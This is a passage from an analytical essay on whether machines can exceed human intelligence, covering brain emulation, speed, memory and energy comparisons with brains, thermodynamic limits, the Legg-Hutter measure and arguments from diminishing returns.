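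Biological naturalism would become an objection about how well machines can perform if only a conscious being could do some tasks well. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield comes close to this view, since according to Awret she thinks consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. She would need to show that no unconscious process could produce the same decisions. Chalmers allows that consciousness may affect behaviour, but sees little reason to doubt that a machine could reproduce the effect.

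### Bodies

Another group of critics holds that intelligence depends on having a body and living in a world. Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that skilled people rely mostly on bodily know-how and a feel for the situation, not on rules. Francis Heylighen similarly argues that the brain is inseparable from its surroundings. This objection does concern performance, since it implies that a disembodied program will fail at tasks people find easy.

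In his reply, Chalmers says engineers can give AI a robot body or simulate a body and its surroundings along with the brain. This would take more computing power, but the objection doesn't require the body to be alive. Dreyfus's point about rules applies mainly to programs that people write by hand. Artificial neural networks learn from examples and can pick up skills that nobody knows how to put into rules.

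It is also unclear how much of a body a mind needs. People who become almost completely paralysed can still do physics or write books, although they learned to think while they could move. Language models are a more direct test, because they learn largely from text, without ever having a body. They can write essays and working computer programs, which suggests that many mental tasks do not need a body. Physical tasks, such as folding laundry in an unfamiliar house, would require at least a robot.

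### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. According to Rapaport's summary in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), they argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that can predict what the brain will do. They say no model can do this for a complex system like the brain, because its behaviour depends on a long history, not just on the last step or two, and averages from the past are a poor guide to its future.

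This objection is about performance, and if it were sound it would block the argument. Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, finds several gaps in it. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the mathematics we know cannot model the brain, not that no mathematics could. Their main authority on complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic". They also demand perfection in tasks that people do imperfectly. For example, they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers have accidents, and a car that had fewer serious ones would already be better.

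The test should also be whether a machine can do as well as a person, not whether it can predict what that person will do. Nobody can predict exactly how Yusuf will reply to a friend's joke, and he might reply differently if the moment came again. To match him at conversation, a machine would only need to give a reply as good as his. Similarly, weather models cannot predict whether it will rain in London on a given day three months from now, but they can generate realistic weather for that day.

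Rapaport also argues that emulating the brain is not the only route to intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith held that mastery of language was necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and that no adequate training data for it could exist. Their book came out a few months before ChatGPT. Language models have since learned to hold long conversations on almost any subject by training on text, without anyone modelling a brain. This is far more than one would have expected from their argument, though critics can still deny that it is mastery.

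### How far brain emulation has got

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

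To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models reproduce |
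|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system | Basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 71 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Responses of visual cortex to videos |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | No comparable results |

The fly gives the best evidence that a wiring diagram can reveal what a brain does. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain. They took the connections from the wiring diagram and used the chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excited or quietened others. Each model neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total passed a threshold. When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and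 which ones a fly needs to start feeding. But the model reproduces only some of a fly's reactions. It does not learn, and it leaves out most of the slower chemical signals that change how circuits behave.

The MICrONS project published the mouse data in 2025, covering about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Before mapping this piece of visual cortex, the researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the living mouse watched videos. They also trained an artificial network on recordings from several mice. It predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and even to unfamiliar patterns such as moving dots, but it does not predict the mouse's behavior. Because the network learned from the recordings rather than the wiring, it is a simulation in the terms of Zanichelli and colleagues.

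A human emulation is much further off. The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked only 104 of them. Mapping all 86 billion neurons in a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more, because human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. Computing speed is less of a problem. At the highest rate that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse neuron, 4 million calculations a second, a human brain would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, which the largest supercomputers already exceed. It is harder to provide enough memory and to move data between chips fast enough.

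Even a complete wiring diagram would leave out much about a brain. Electron microscopy shows where neurons connect but reveals little about how strong the connections are or which ion channels and receptors each cell has. In small animals, researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording the living brain, but nobody can record every neuron in a human one. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn how structure determines activity in flies and fish, then apply those rules to mammals. This may be difficult, since scientists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram since 1986 and no model yet reproduces everything its 302 neurons do.

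These difficulties make emulation unlikely to produce human-level AI soon. They do not show that thinking needs living tissue, because missing measurements could prevent people from copying a brain even if the brain had no special power.

### What existing machines have settled

If even one machine can do a task, the task does not need a living brain. This is true of chess, Go and some kinds of mathematical proof. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students that requires original proofs.

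Language models owe their abilities partly to the living people who wrote their training text, but people also learn most of what they know from others. Some systems don't depend on human examples at all. In 2017 AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and it beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

Machines' success at some tasks does not prove that they could do every task, and the argument about superintelligence concerns nearly all of them. Some tasks are also hard to score. People disagree about what counts as good advice to a grieving friend, so they may keep disagreeing about whether a machine gives it. Success at separate tasks also does not show that one system could combine them over months of work on an unfamiliar problem, as a scientist does. But a critic who thinks such work needs living tissue now has to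 explain what the tissue contributes that no other material could. Lucas and Penrose tried to do this for mathematics, and their argument fails. Whether any of these machines is conscious is still an open question that good performance alone cannot answer.

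## Which limits machines escape and which remain

Machines that think without living tissue do not have to share the brain's limits on size, speed and memory. Current AI systems far exceed some of those limits but barely exceed others, and they need much more electricity and training data than a person does.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems: fast input and output, fast internal processing, large memory, the ability to move from one computer to another, exact copying, and direct sharing of what each copy learns. All six grow as computers improve. The table compares the brain with current language models. Engineers measure the speed and memory of these models in tokens, pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word.

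| Limit | Human brain | Current AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, inside a skull | 1.6 trillion parameters in one large model |
| Signal speed | About 100 metres a second at most | About half the speed of light |
| Working memory | A few items | About 1 million tokens |
| Reading | About 250 words a minute | Several books in seconds |
| Output | About 160 words a minute in speech | About 2,400 to 3,500 words a minute in text |
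| Lifespan | Under a million hours | No fixed limit |
| Copying | Impossible | Minutes |
| Sharing what it learns | Slowly, through language | Directly, between identical copies |

### Size, memory and copying

Parameters are the adjustable connection strengths in an artificial network, and its closest equivalent to synapses. The largest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. A human brain has 60 to 600 times as many synapses, and each synapse may do more than a parameter does. But the birth canal and food supply don't limit a network's size, so developers can enlarge it for as long as they can pay for chips and power.

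Machines have a much clearer lead in working memory. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, can take in 1 million tokens at once, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. That is about 750,000 words, more than *War and Peace*. The programmer Simon Willison reports that on OpenAI's own test of finding passages planted in long texts, the model scored 100% at lengths of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million. However, finding a passage is easier than reasoning about everything in the text, and Genewein and colleagues still count very long tasks among the weaknesses of today's models.

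A program can outlast the computer it runs on, because its operators can pause it, back it up, and move or copy it to new chips. At one byte per parameter, the DeepSeek model takes up 1.6 trillion bytes, and a connection of 100 billion bits a second can transfer it in about two minutes. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human action, a person would need about 40,000 years to dictate the same numbers. Because a trained model can be copied, developers pay to train it only once, whereas each new surgeon has to train for years even if thousands of others already know how to operate.

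Copies can also pool what they learn. Each copy works out from its own experience how its parameters should change. A computer then averages the changes and applies them to all the copies. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else act is sometimes not enough to learn how to act. Suppose a doctor gives a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, but the records leave out how they looked. A machine that learns from the records may conclude that the drug is harmful, because the people who took it died more often. If the machine had chosen the treatments itself, it could have tested the drug properly.

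Most current models also stop learning when their training ends. A copy that spends a day on a problem usually keeps only its notes, unless developers train the model again. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning as another clear weakness. For now, the advantage of sharing what copies learn is therefore larger in training than in daily use.

Losing a limit could be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep models of the world because they can communicate so little of what they think. They have to compress their thoughts into abstractions and guess what others mean. A machine with fast input and output may not need to do this and so may never learn to. The argument resembles Griffiths's account of how limits shape human thought. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, though it is unclear whether they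 pick up enough.

### Thinking 10,000 times faster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a popular comparison between brains and chips in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors, the switches in a computer chip, can switch billions of times a second, while they put the top rate of neurons at about a hundred firings a second. They suppose that doing the work of one spike takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another. The calculation, with a billion switches a second, is:

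- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000,000 spikes' worth of work a second
- 1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 times the speed of a neuron

At that speed, a machine could do a year's thinking in 53 minutes.

The result depends on the firing rate Yudkowsky and Soares choose. In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell puts the upper limit at about 1,000 firings a second, which would reduce the answer to 1,000 times. The calculation also leaves out the work a neuron does to decide whether to fire. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took well over a thousand steps in a row, but they know of no agreed figure. They present the comparison as a point about what physics allows, not a forecast of how a simulated neuron would perform.

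A bigger assumption is that every transistor has the data it needs when it needs it. Cannell argues that a graphics chip, the kind that runs most AI, can do about as many calculations a second as a brain but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network. The network would therefore have to be spread over about 1,000 chips, which could run 1,000 copies of it at about human speed but could not run one copy 1,000 times faster.

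Measured writing speeds are far below 10,000 times the human rate. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second, though its Korean page lists 71. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 78.1 for the DeepSeek model. At 54 tokens a second, a model writes about 2,400 words a minute, or 15 times the speed of ordinary conversation.

A chip running at a billion cycles a second completes nearly 20 million cycles in the time GPT-6 Astra takes to write one token. Much of the delay comes from moving data. The DeepSeek model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. At one byte per parameter and 78 tokens a second, the chips have to fetch about 3.8 trillion bytes from memory every second to write for a single user. Using the same fetches to serve many users lowers the cost but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

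Customers can buy more speed, but not cheaply. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster at six times the normal price.

A language model reads much faster than it writes because it has the whole text from the start and can process many words at once. When it writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so it must produce them one at a time. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours for a 90,000-word novel, so a model that takes ten seconds is about 2,000 times as fast.

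A system can write very quickly and still take a long time to finish a whole task, because it has to reason, act and check the result many times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and scores 72.6%. Its predecessor took about 75 minutes. These times come from OpenAI's own simulations.

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison therefore describes present machines poorly. But Cannell's argument does not rule out their figure, because the memory problem he describes is specific to today's chips. He estimates that hardware as efficient as the brain, with memory and processing in the same place, would use about 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster than neurons. At 10,000 times faster than neurons, it would then use about 100 kilowatts, which is very little for a data centre. Nobody has yet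 built such hardware at that scale.

### Learning from little data

Brains still learn from far fewer examples than machines do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would hear 146 million by the age of 20. Genewein and colleagues mention text collections of three trillion tokens, which contain about 15,000 times as many words.

The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. A child also sees, touches and moves things, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. A language model learns far more facts than any child. Machines can also learn in less time, even when they need more data. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, points out that a network can learn to recognise objects in a week, many months faster than a baby.

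Inefficient learning does little harm in areas like chess, where developers can produce as much practice as they like. It matters more when data is scarce, as with a new disease that has only 40 known patients. It may also slow progress in language models, because high-quality human text could run out later this decade, according to an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. Developers may be able to replace human text with simulations and model-written text, but training on model-written text can make today's models worse.

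Even an ideal learner would need some data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a method that considers every explanation of the data a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and reduces the weight of those that predict badly. No method makes fewer prediction errors on average across all the worlds a computer could simulate, with simpler worlds counting for more. No computer can run it exactly, because there are infinitely many explanations and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer. The method sets a limit on data efficiency, but it doesn't show how close the brain comes to that limit.

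### The energy objection

A brain uses about 15 to 20 watts, while the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. A 400-megawatt centre uses as much power as 20 million brains. But a data centre may serve millions of people at once by running many copies of a model, so the power used by each running copy is a better comparison.

Cannell estimates in his comments that 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network would use about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt each. That is 100 times his estimate for a brain, but only ten times what a whole human body uses. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for each copy would cost less than $900 a year. Nobody has built such a network, but if he is roughly right, electricity would be a small part of the cost of replacing a worker.

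Other writers think energy rules out superintelligence altogether. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint, calculate its power as

E = E(brain) × f × G × s

Here E(brain) is the power of a human brain, which they put at 12 watts, and f is how many times more energy a computer uses for the same work. G is the number of human brains the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. They set G at 8 million, their estimate of how many people's thinking goes into running human society, and s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With f at 2.7 × 10¹⁴, the machine would need 7.8 × 10²² watts, hundreds of thousands of times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

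The result depends almost entirely on f, which comes from a very detailed simulation of mouse brain tissue. The computer drew 270 kilowatts for about eight hours, using 7.8 billion joules, to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one second of its activity would take 78 trillion joules, about 6.5 × 10¹² times what the brain uses. The published value of f is about 40 times higher, apparently because of arithmetic slips, including a slowdown figure that is ten times too large.

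Their main estimate would still be absurdly large after the correction. But they give an optimistic case, in which the machine has to surpass only one person and uses a thousandth of the energy of the detailed simulation. They calculate that this would take 10¹³ watts, about eight times the generating capacity of the United States. The correction lowers this to about 2.3 × 10¹¹ watts, or a fifth of that capacity. That would be extremely expensive, but a country could produce that much power.

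The value of f matters only if a thinking machine has to do what a simulated brain does. Sandberg rejected this assumption in 2016, in reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 trillion watts. Sandberg gave the example of adding up a thousand numbers, which takes a computer microseconds but might take a person an hour, with billions of neurons active the whole time. Simulating that person would use far more energy than a calculator needs for the same sum.

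Even a simulation can often leave out detail. Sandberg notes that a standard model of the currents in a neuron takes about 1,200 calculations per millisecond, while a simpler model takes 13 and reproduces much of the same firing. Brains show that thinking can take as little energy as they use, and other ways of thinking might take less energy than copying a brain.

Stiefel and Coggan disagree with this reasoning. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but hold that it must do the same amount of computation, and they do not count success in limited areas or at writing text. Yet machines can now write programs and prove theorems without simulating the chemistry of neurons. The assumption that a machine must match the brain's computation is false for those tasks, though it could still be true of abilities that machines lack.

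Energy does limit how many such machines there could be. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a commenter puts world power production at no more than 5 trillion watts, enough to run 250 million AI systems at 20 kilowatts each. Better hardware and software would raise that number. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

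### How close the brain is to the physical limit

If the brain were already about as efficient as physics allows, machines could surpass it only by using more energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer found that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A box can store one bit as the position of a single molecule, with left for 0 and right for 1. To erase the bit, a machine has to leave the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the box falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

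The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At temperature T, this means releasing heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Sandberg gives 1.3 × 10⁻²¹, which appears to be a slip. A 20-watt brain could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

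Nobody knows how many bits the brain really erases. The table gives three possible counts, based on figures in Sandberg's paper.

| What uses up bits | Bits erased a second | Least power needed | How many times more the brain uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each spike, at one bit | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts | 70 billion |
| Each signal at a synapse, at one bit | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ watts | 7 million |
| Each step in a detailed model of every synapse | 10²¹ | 3 watts | 7 |

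The brain looks close to Landauer's limit only if nearly all the detailed electrical activity at its synapses counts as computation. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that most of the brain's computation is probably visible as information passing between synapses, and that getting near the limit requires a very different assumption. Jess Riedel, another physicist, also thinks it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use because the brain needs so much energy (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Even if he is right, the brain could still be far above Landauer's limit if cells cannot get closer.

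Cannell reaches a much higher minimum in *Brain Efficiency*. He argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size, for three reasons:

- Reliability: erasing a bit at Landauer's minimum gives the right result only about half the time, and a reliable switch needs about 50 times as much energy.
- Precision: a synapse multiplies signals of varying strength, and doing this accurately takes about 100,000 charged particles.
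- Wiring: a signal loses energy in every nanometre or so of wire, as if the wire copied the bit again and again.

He calculates that the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt and its synapses between 0.1 and 1 watt. The whole brain uses about 10 watts.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous critic DaemonicSigil, answers each point. A reliable switch has to hold more energy than the minimum, but a machine can recover most of it afterwards. Synapses work with varying signals, but a computer can multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally, which has a minimum energy below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

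*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a test of the wiring claim with a real cable. Over 100 metres, the cable loses 0.906 watts and could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while Cannell's lower bound was about 10. The cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, but it still refutes a lower bound meant to hold for any ordinary wire. The physicist Steven Byrnes added that the voltage in a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same time, so the wire does not copy a bit from one piece to the next.

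Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. Reversible computers, which recover the energy, may never be practical. That is a reasonable engineering forecast, but a much weaker claim than a law of physics. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman in these subjects, sympathised with Cannell at first but became much more sceptical, especially of his model of wires.

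Even if Cannell were right about energy per calculation, machines might still do much better than people. One commenter on his post points out that birds fly efficiently on very little food, but an aeroplane that burns tonnes of fuel gets from New York to London much sooner. Engineers can likewise supply a machine with thousands of times more power than the 20 watts a brain has to run on.

### Limits on any mind

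Some limits apply to any mind, whatever it is made of. Genewein and colleagues group them under physics, real time, the handling of matter, missing information, complexity and logic.

Nothing can send information faster than light, which travels about 30 cm in a billionth of a second. A signal travelling along the Earth's surface needs at least 67 thousandths of a second to reach the other side of the world. To a mind that thought 10,000 times faster than a person, this delay would seem like 11 minutes. A very fast mind therefore has to be compact, or consist of parts that work for long periods without exchanging signals. Larger brains face a similar trade-off, but in machines it arises at far greater sizes and speeds. Physics also limits how much information a space can hold and how fast matter can process it. The limit on processing speed, called Bremermann's limit, is about 10⁵⁰ bits a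 second for each kilogram, which is too high to matter for any machine that people might build soon.

Experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Suppose a team needs ten years to develop a drug, with two years spent thinking and eight waiting for trial results. If a machine did the thinking 10,000 times faster, that part would take less than two hours, but the project would still take eight years. A more intelligent planner might choose better drugs, need fewer trials or run several at once. Simulation could replace some of the waiting, but nobody can yet simulate a human body accurately enough to replace a drug trial. Building things also takes time, energy and materials.

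Missing information is another obstacle. If no trace survives of what someone ate on a certain day in 1750, no one can work it out, however intelligent. Predictions can fail for a similar reason, because small errors in measurement grow in systems such as the weather. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would keep the forecast useful for only about 20 more days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

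Computational complexity limits what a mind can work out even when it has all the facts. In Leila's knapsack problem, each extra item doubles the number of possible sets. A machine that checks every set would have to be a million times faster to handle 20 more items. Better methods exist, but nobody knows one that quickly finds the best set in every case, and most experts think there is none. Known methods can still quickly find a set worth at least 99% as much as the best one.

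Finally, no method can answer certain questions in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". Either prediction would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist. People and machines can still settle the question for many programs. For similar reasons, no computer can achieve the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, though better systems can come closer to it.

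These limits rule out a mind that knows everything, predicts everything or gets results instantly. They apply to people too, and none of them lies at the human level. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can easily tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could manage a particular achievement, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

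## Whether ability levels off near the human level

Physics and logic allow ability well above the human level, but machines might still level off near it if each further gain required far more resources than the last. The returns premise is the contrary claim that easing the limits increases ability and not just resource use. The evidence on brains was discouraging, since extra tissue needs so much extra wiring. Machines have different resource requirements, so the premise could be true of them even if it is false of neurons.

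### Methods that people can extend

Chalmers uses the name "extension premise" for the claim that human-level AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any person. His argument has three steps:

1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce AI more intelligent than any person.

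The second and third steps follow from the meaning of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. Some ways of making intelligence are not extendible. People already make human-level minds by having children, but getting better at reproduction would not make the children geniuses. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because it only copies existing minds. Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can give a learning system a better algorithm or train it for longer.

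Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, replies that better learning algorithms have been slow and hard to find. An algorithm's performance on a task often stops improving, whatever adjustments researchers try. He adds that getting better at a task does not make a system better at improving itself. Networks that learned to recognise speech, for example, did nothing to improve deep learning.

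This is a good objection to rapid self-improvement, but the extension premise can be true even if people do all the improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together raise the effective computing power for AI about tenfold a year. Developers have been extending one broad method, training large neural networks, for more than a decade. Their success is good evidence that the method works up to roughly the human level in many tasks, but weaker evidence about what happens beyond it.

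Chalmers thinks human intelligence is unlikely to be a local peak, because intelligence depends on so many features of a design that a small change to at least one of them would probably improve it. Designers can also move directly to a very different design, which natural selection cannot do.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

A scale of intelligence that did not depend on people would help to show how much room there is above them. The Legg-Hutter score is one such scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where an agent's score is

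Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, and μ is a task together with the world in which the agent does it. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that task, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the task, so each extra bit halves the task's weight. The sum runs over every task that a computer could simulate.

Suppose there were only three tasks, and two agents performed as follows:

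| Length of shortest program | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 1 |
| Total score | | 0.300 | 0.301 |

Agent B can do everything A can and has also mastered the hardest task, but its score is only 0.3% higher. A task such as running a hospital would need a program far longer than 10 bits, so it would add almost nothing to the score. A small difference in score can therefore correspond to a large difference in useful ability.

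AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans its actions using Solomonoff's method of prediction, has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI either, but Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that approximate it and are guaranteed to improve with more computing. Nothing in the theory implies a step or a plateau at the human level. However, the simplest of these algorithms need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains in score, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the gains are achievable in practice.

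Legg and Joel Veness turned the measure into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They used randomly generated programs as tasks for several learning algorithms, and the algorithms they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. But the test only ranks algorithms against each other, not against people, so it cannot show how far ability could rise above the human level.

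People score well below the maximum on many tasks that the measure counts as simple, so there is room to score above the human level. For example, a few lines of code can generate a sequence of numbers that looks random. A system that tried enough short programs could find the rule and predict every later number, while almost anyone working unaided would find no pattern. Few tasks of this kind matter much outside the test, though.

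Critics also question the weights. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and in a language with a one-symbol command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest tasks. Legg and Veness accept that some languages would give absurd results, but found that the first plain language they tried gave sensible ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the use of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If simpler worlds do not deserve more weight, a different agent might score highest.

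*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) avoids the infinite sum by using a finite list of tasks, each with a chosen weight and a score between 0 and 1. Most AI benchmarks work roughly this way. Every such test has a maximum score, so scores must eventually level off even if ability keeps rising.

### Gains that shrink

Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit or far below one. Like Chalmers, he points out that gains which keep halving add up to a limited total. A system that starts with a score of 100 and gains 50 points, then 25, then 12.5 and so on never reaches 200.

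Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. In this pattern, a first gain of 50 would be followed by gains of 25, 16.7, 12.5 and so on.

| Score to pass | Improvements needed if each gain is half the last | Improvements needed if gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Never | 4 |
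| 300 | Never | 31 |
| 500 | Never | 1,674 |
| 1,000 | Never | About 37 million |

Yampolskiy is right that diminishing returns need not create a ceiling, but as the table shows, the lack of one may make little practical difference. He also suggests that later discoveries could be bigger than earlier ones, in which case the gains would not shrink. The mathematics cannot establish which pattern real systems follow.

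In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text was roughly proportional to the computing used to train it raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the computing therefore cuts the error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing, which would take six years to reach even if effective computing power grew tenfold every year.

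A modest cut in a system's error rate can still greatly increase what it can do. Suppose Hana's program has to carry out 100 steps and gets each one wrong 1% of the time. It gets all 100 right in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of attempts. If the error rate per step falls to 0.5%, it succeeds in 61%. The number of steps it can complete without error half the time doubles, from 69 to 138.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning against today's language models. They argue that because errors accumulate, a model's chance of staying on track falls exponentially as its output gets longer. This assumes the model never corrects its mistakes. If Hana's program checked each step and redid the ones that looked wrong, it could complete much longer tasks at the same basic error rate.

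David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) makes a philosophical argument from diminishing returns, claiming that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures and that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the first problem with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which now takes about 18 times as many researchers to maintain as it did in the 1970s. They reply that if AI systems could do research, a company might create 18 times as many researchers within weeks by installing more computers. Those researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

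Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. The argument that minds much more capable than ours are possible does not need acceleration. A system that kept improving by the same small amount each year would eventually pass any given level. Walsh also doubts that growth will run away, but in 2016 he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Diminishing returns are a bigger problem for the claim that minds could be much more capable than ours, because a slightly better mind might be practical to build while a vastly better one would take too many resources.

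### Whether people are already general

If human intelligence were already general, perhaps no other mind could differ from it in any important way. In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether it is general. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory and speed to explore many possible moves.

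Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he said that brains are approximately Turing machines, so a system with their design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people had invented chess and aeroplanes with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

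Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer Hassabis in their paper. They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines, but say that equivalence would not matter, because with limited time and memory people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that gives an answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts covers 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cases. If the rule has no pattern, a person could learn it only by memorising every case, which no brain could do.

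No computer could be good at every imaginable task either, and hardly anyone would want one to be. LeCun himself says that machines must specialise too, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. A method can therefore do well only if it suits the problems it meets. The theorems don't show how much better than people a mind could be at the tasks people care about.

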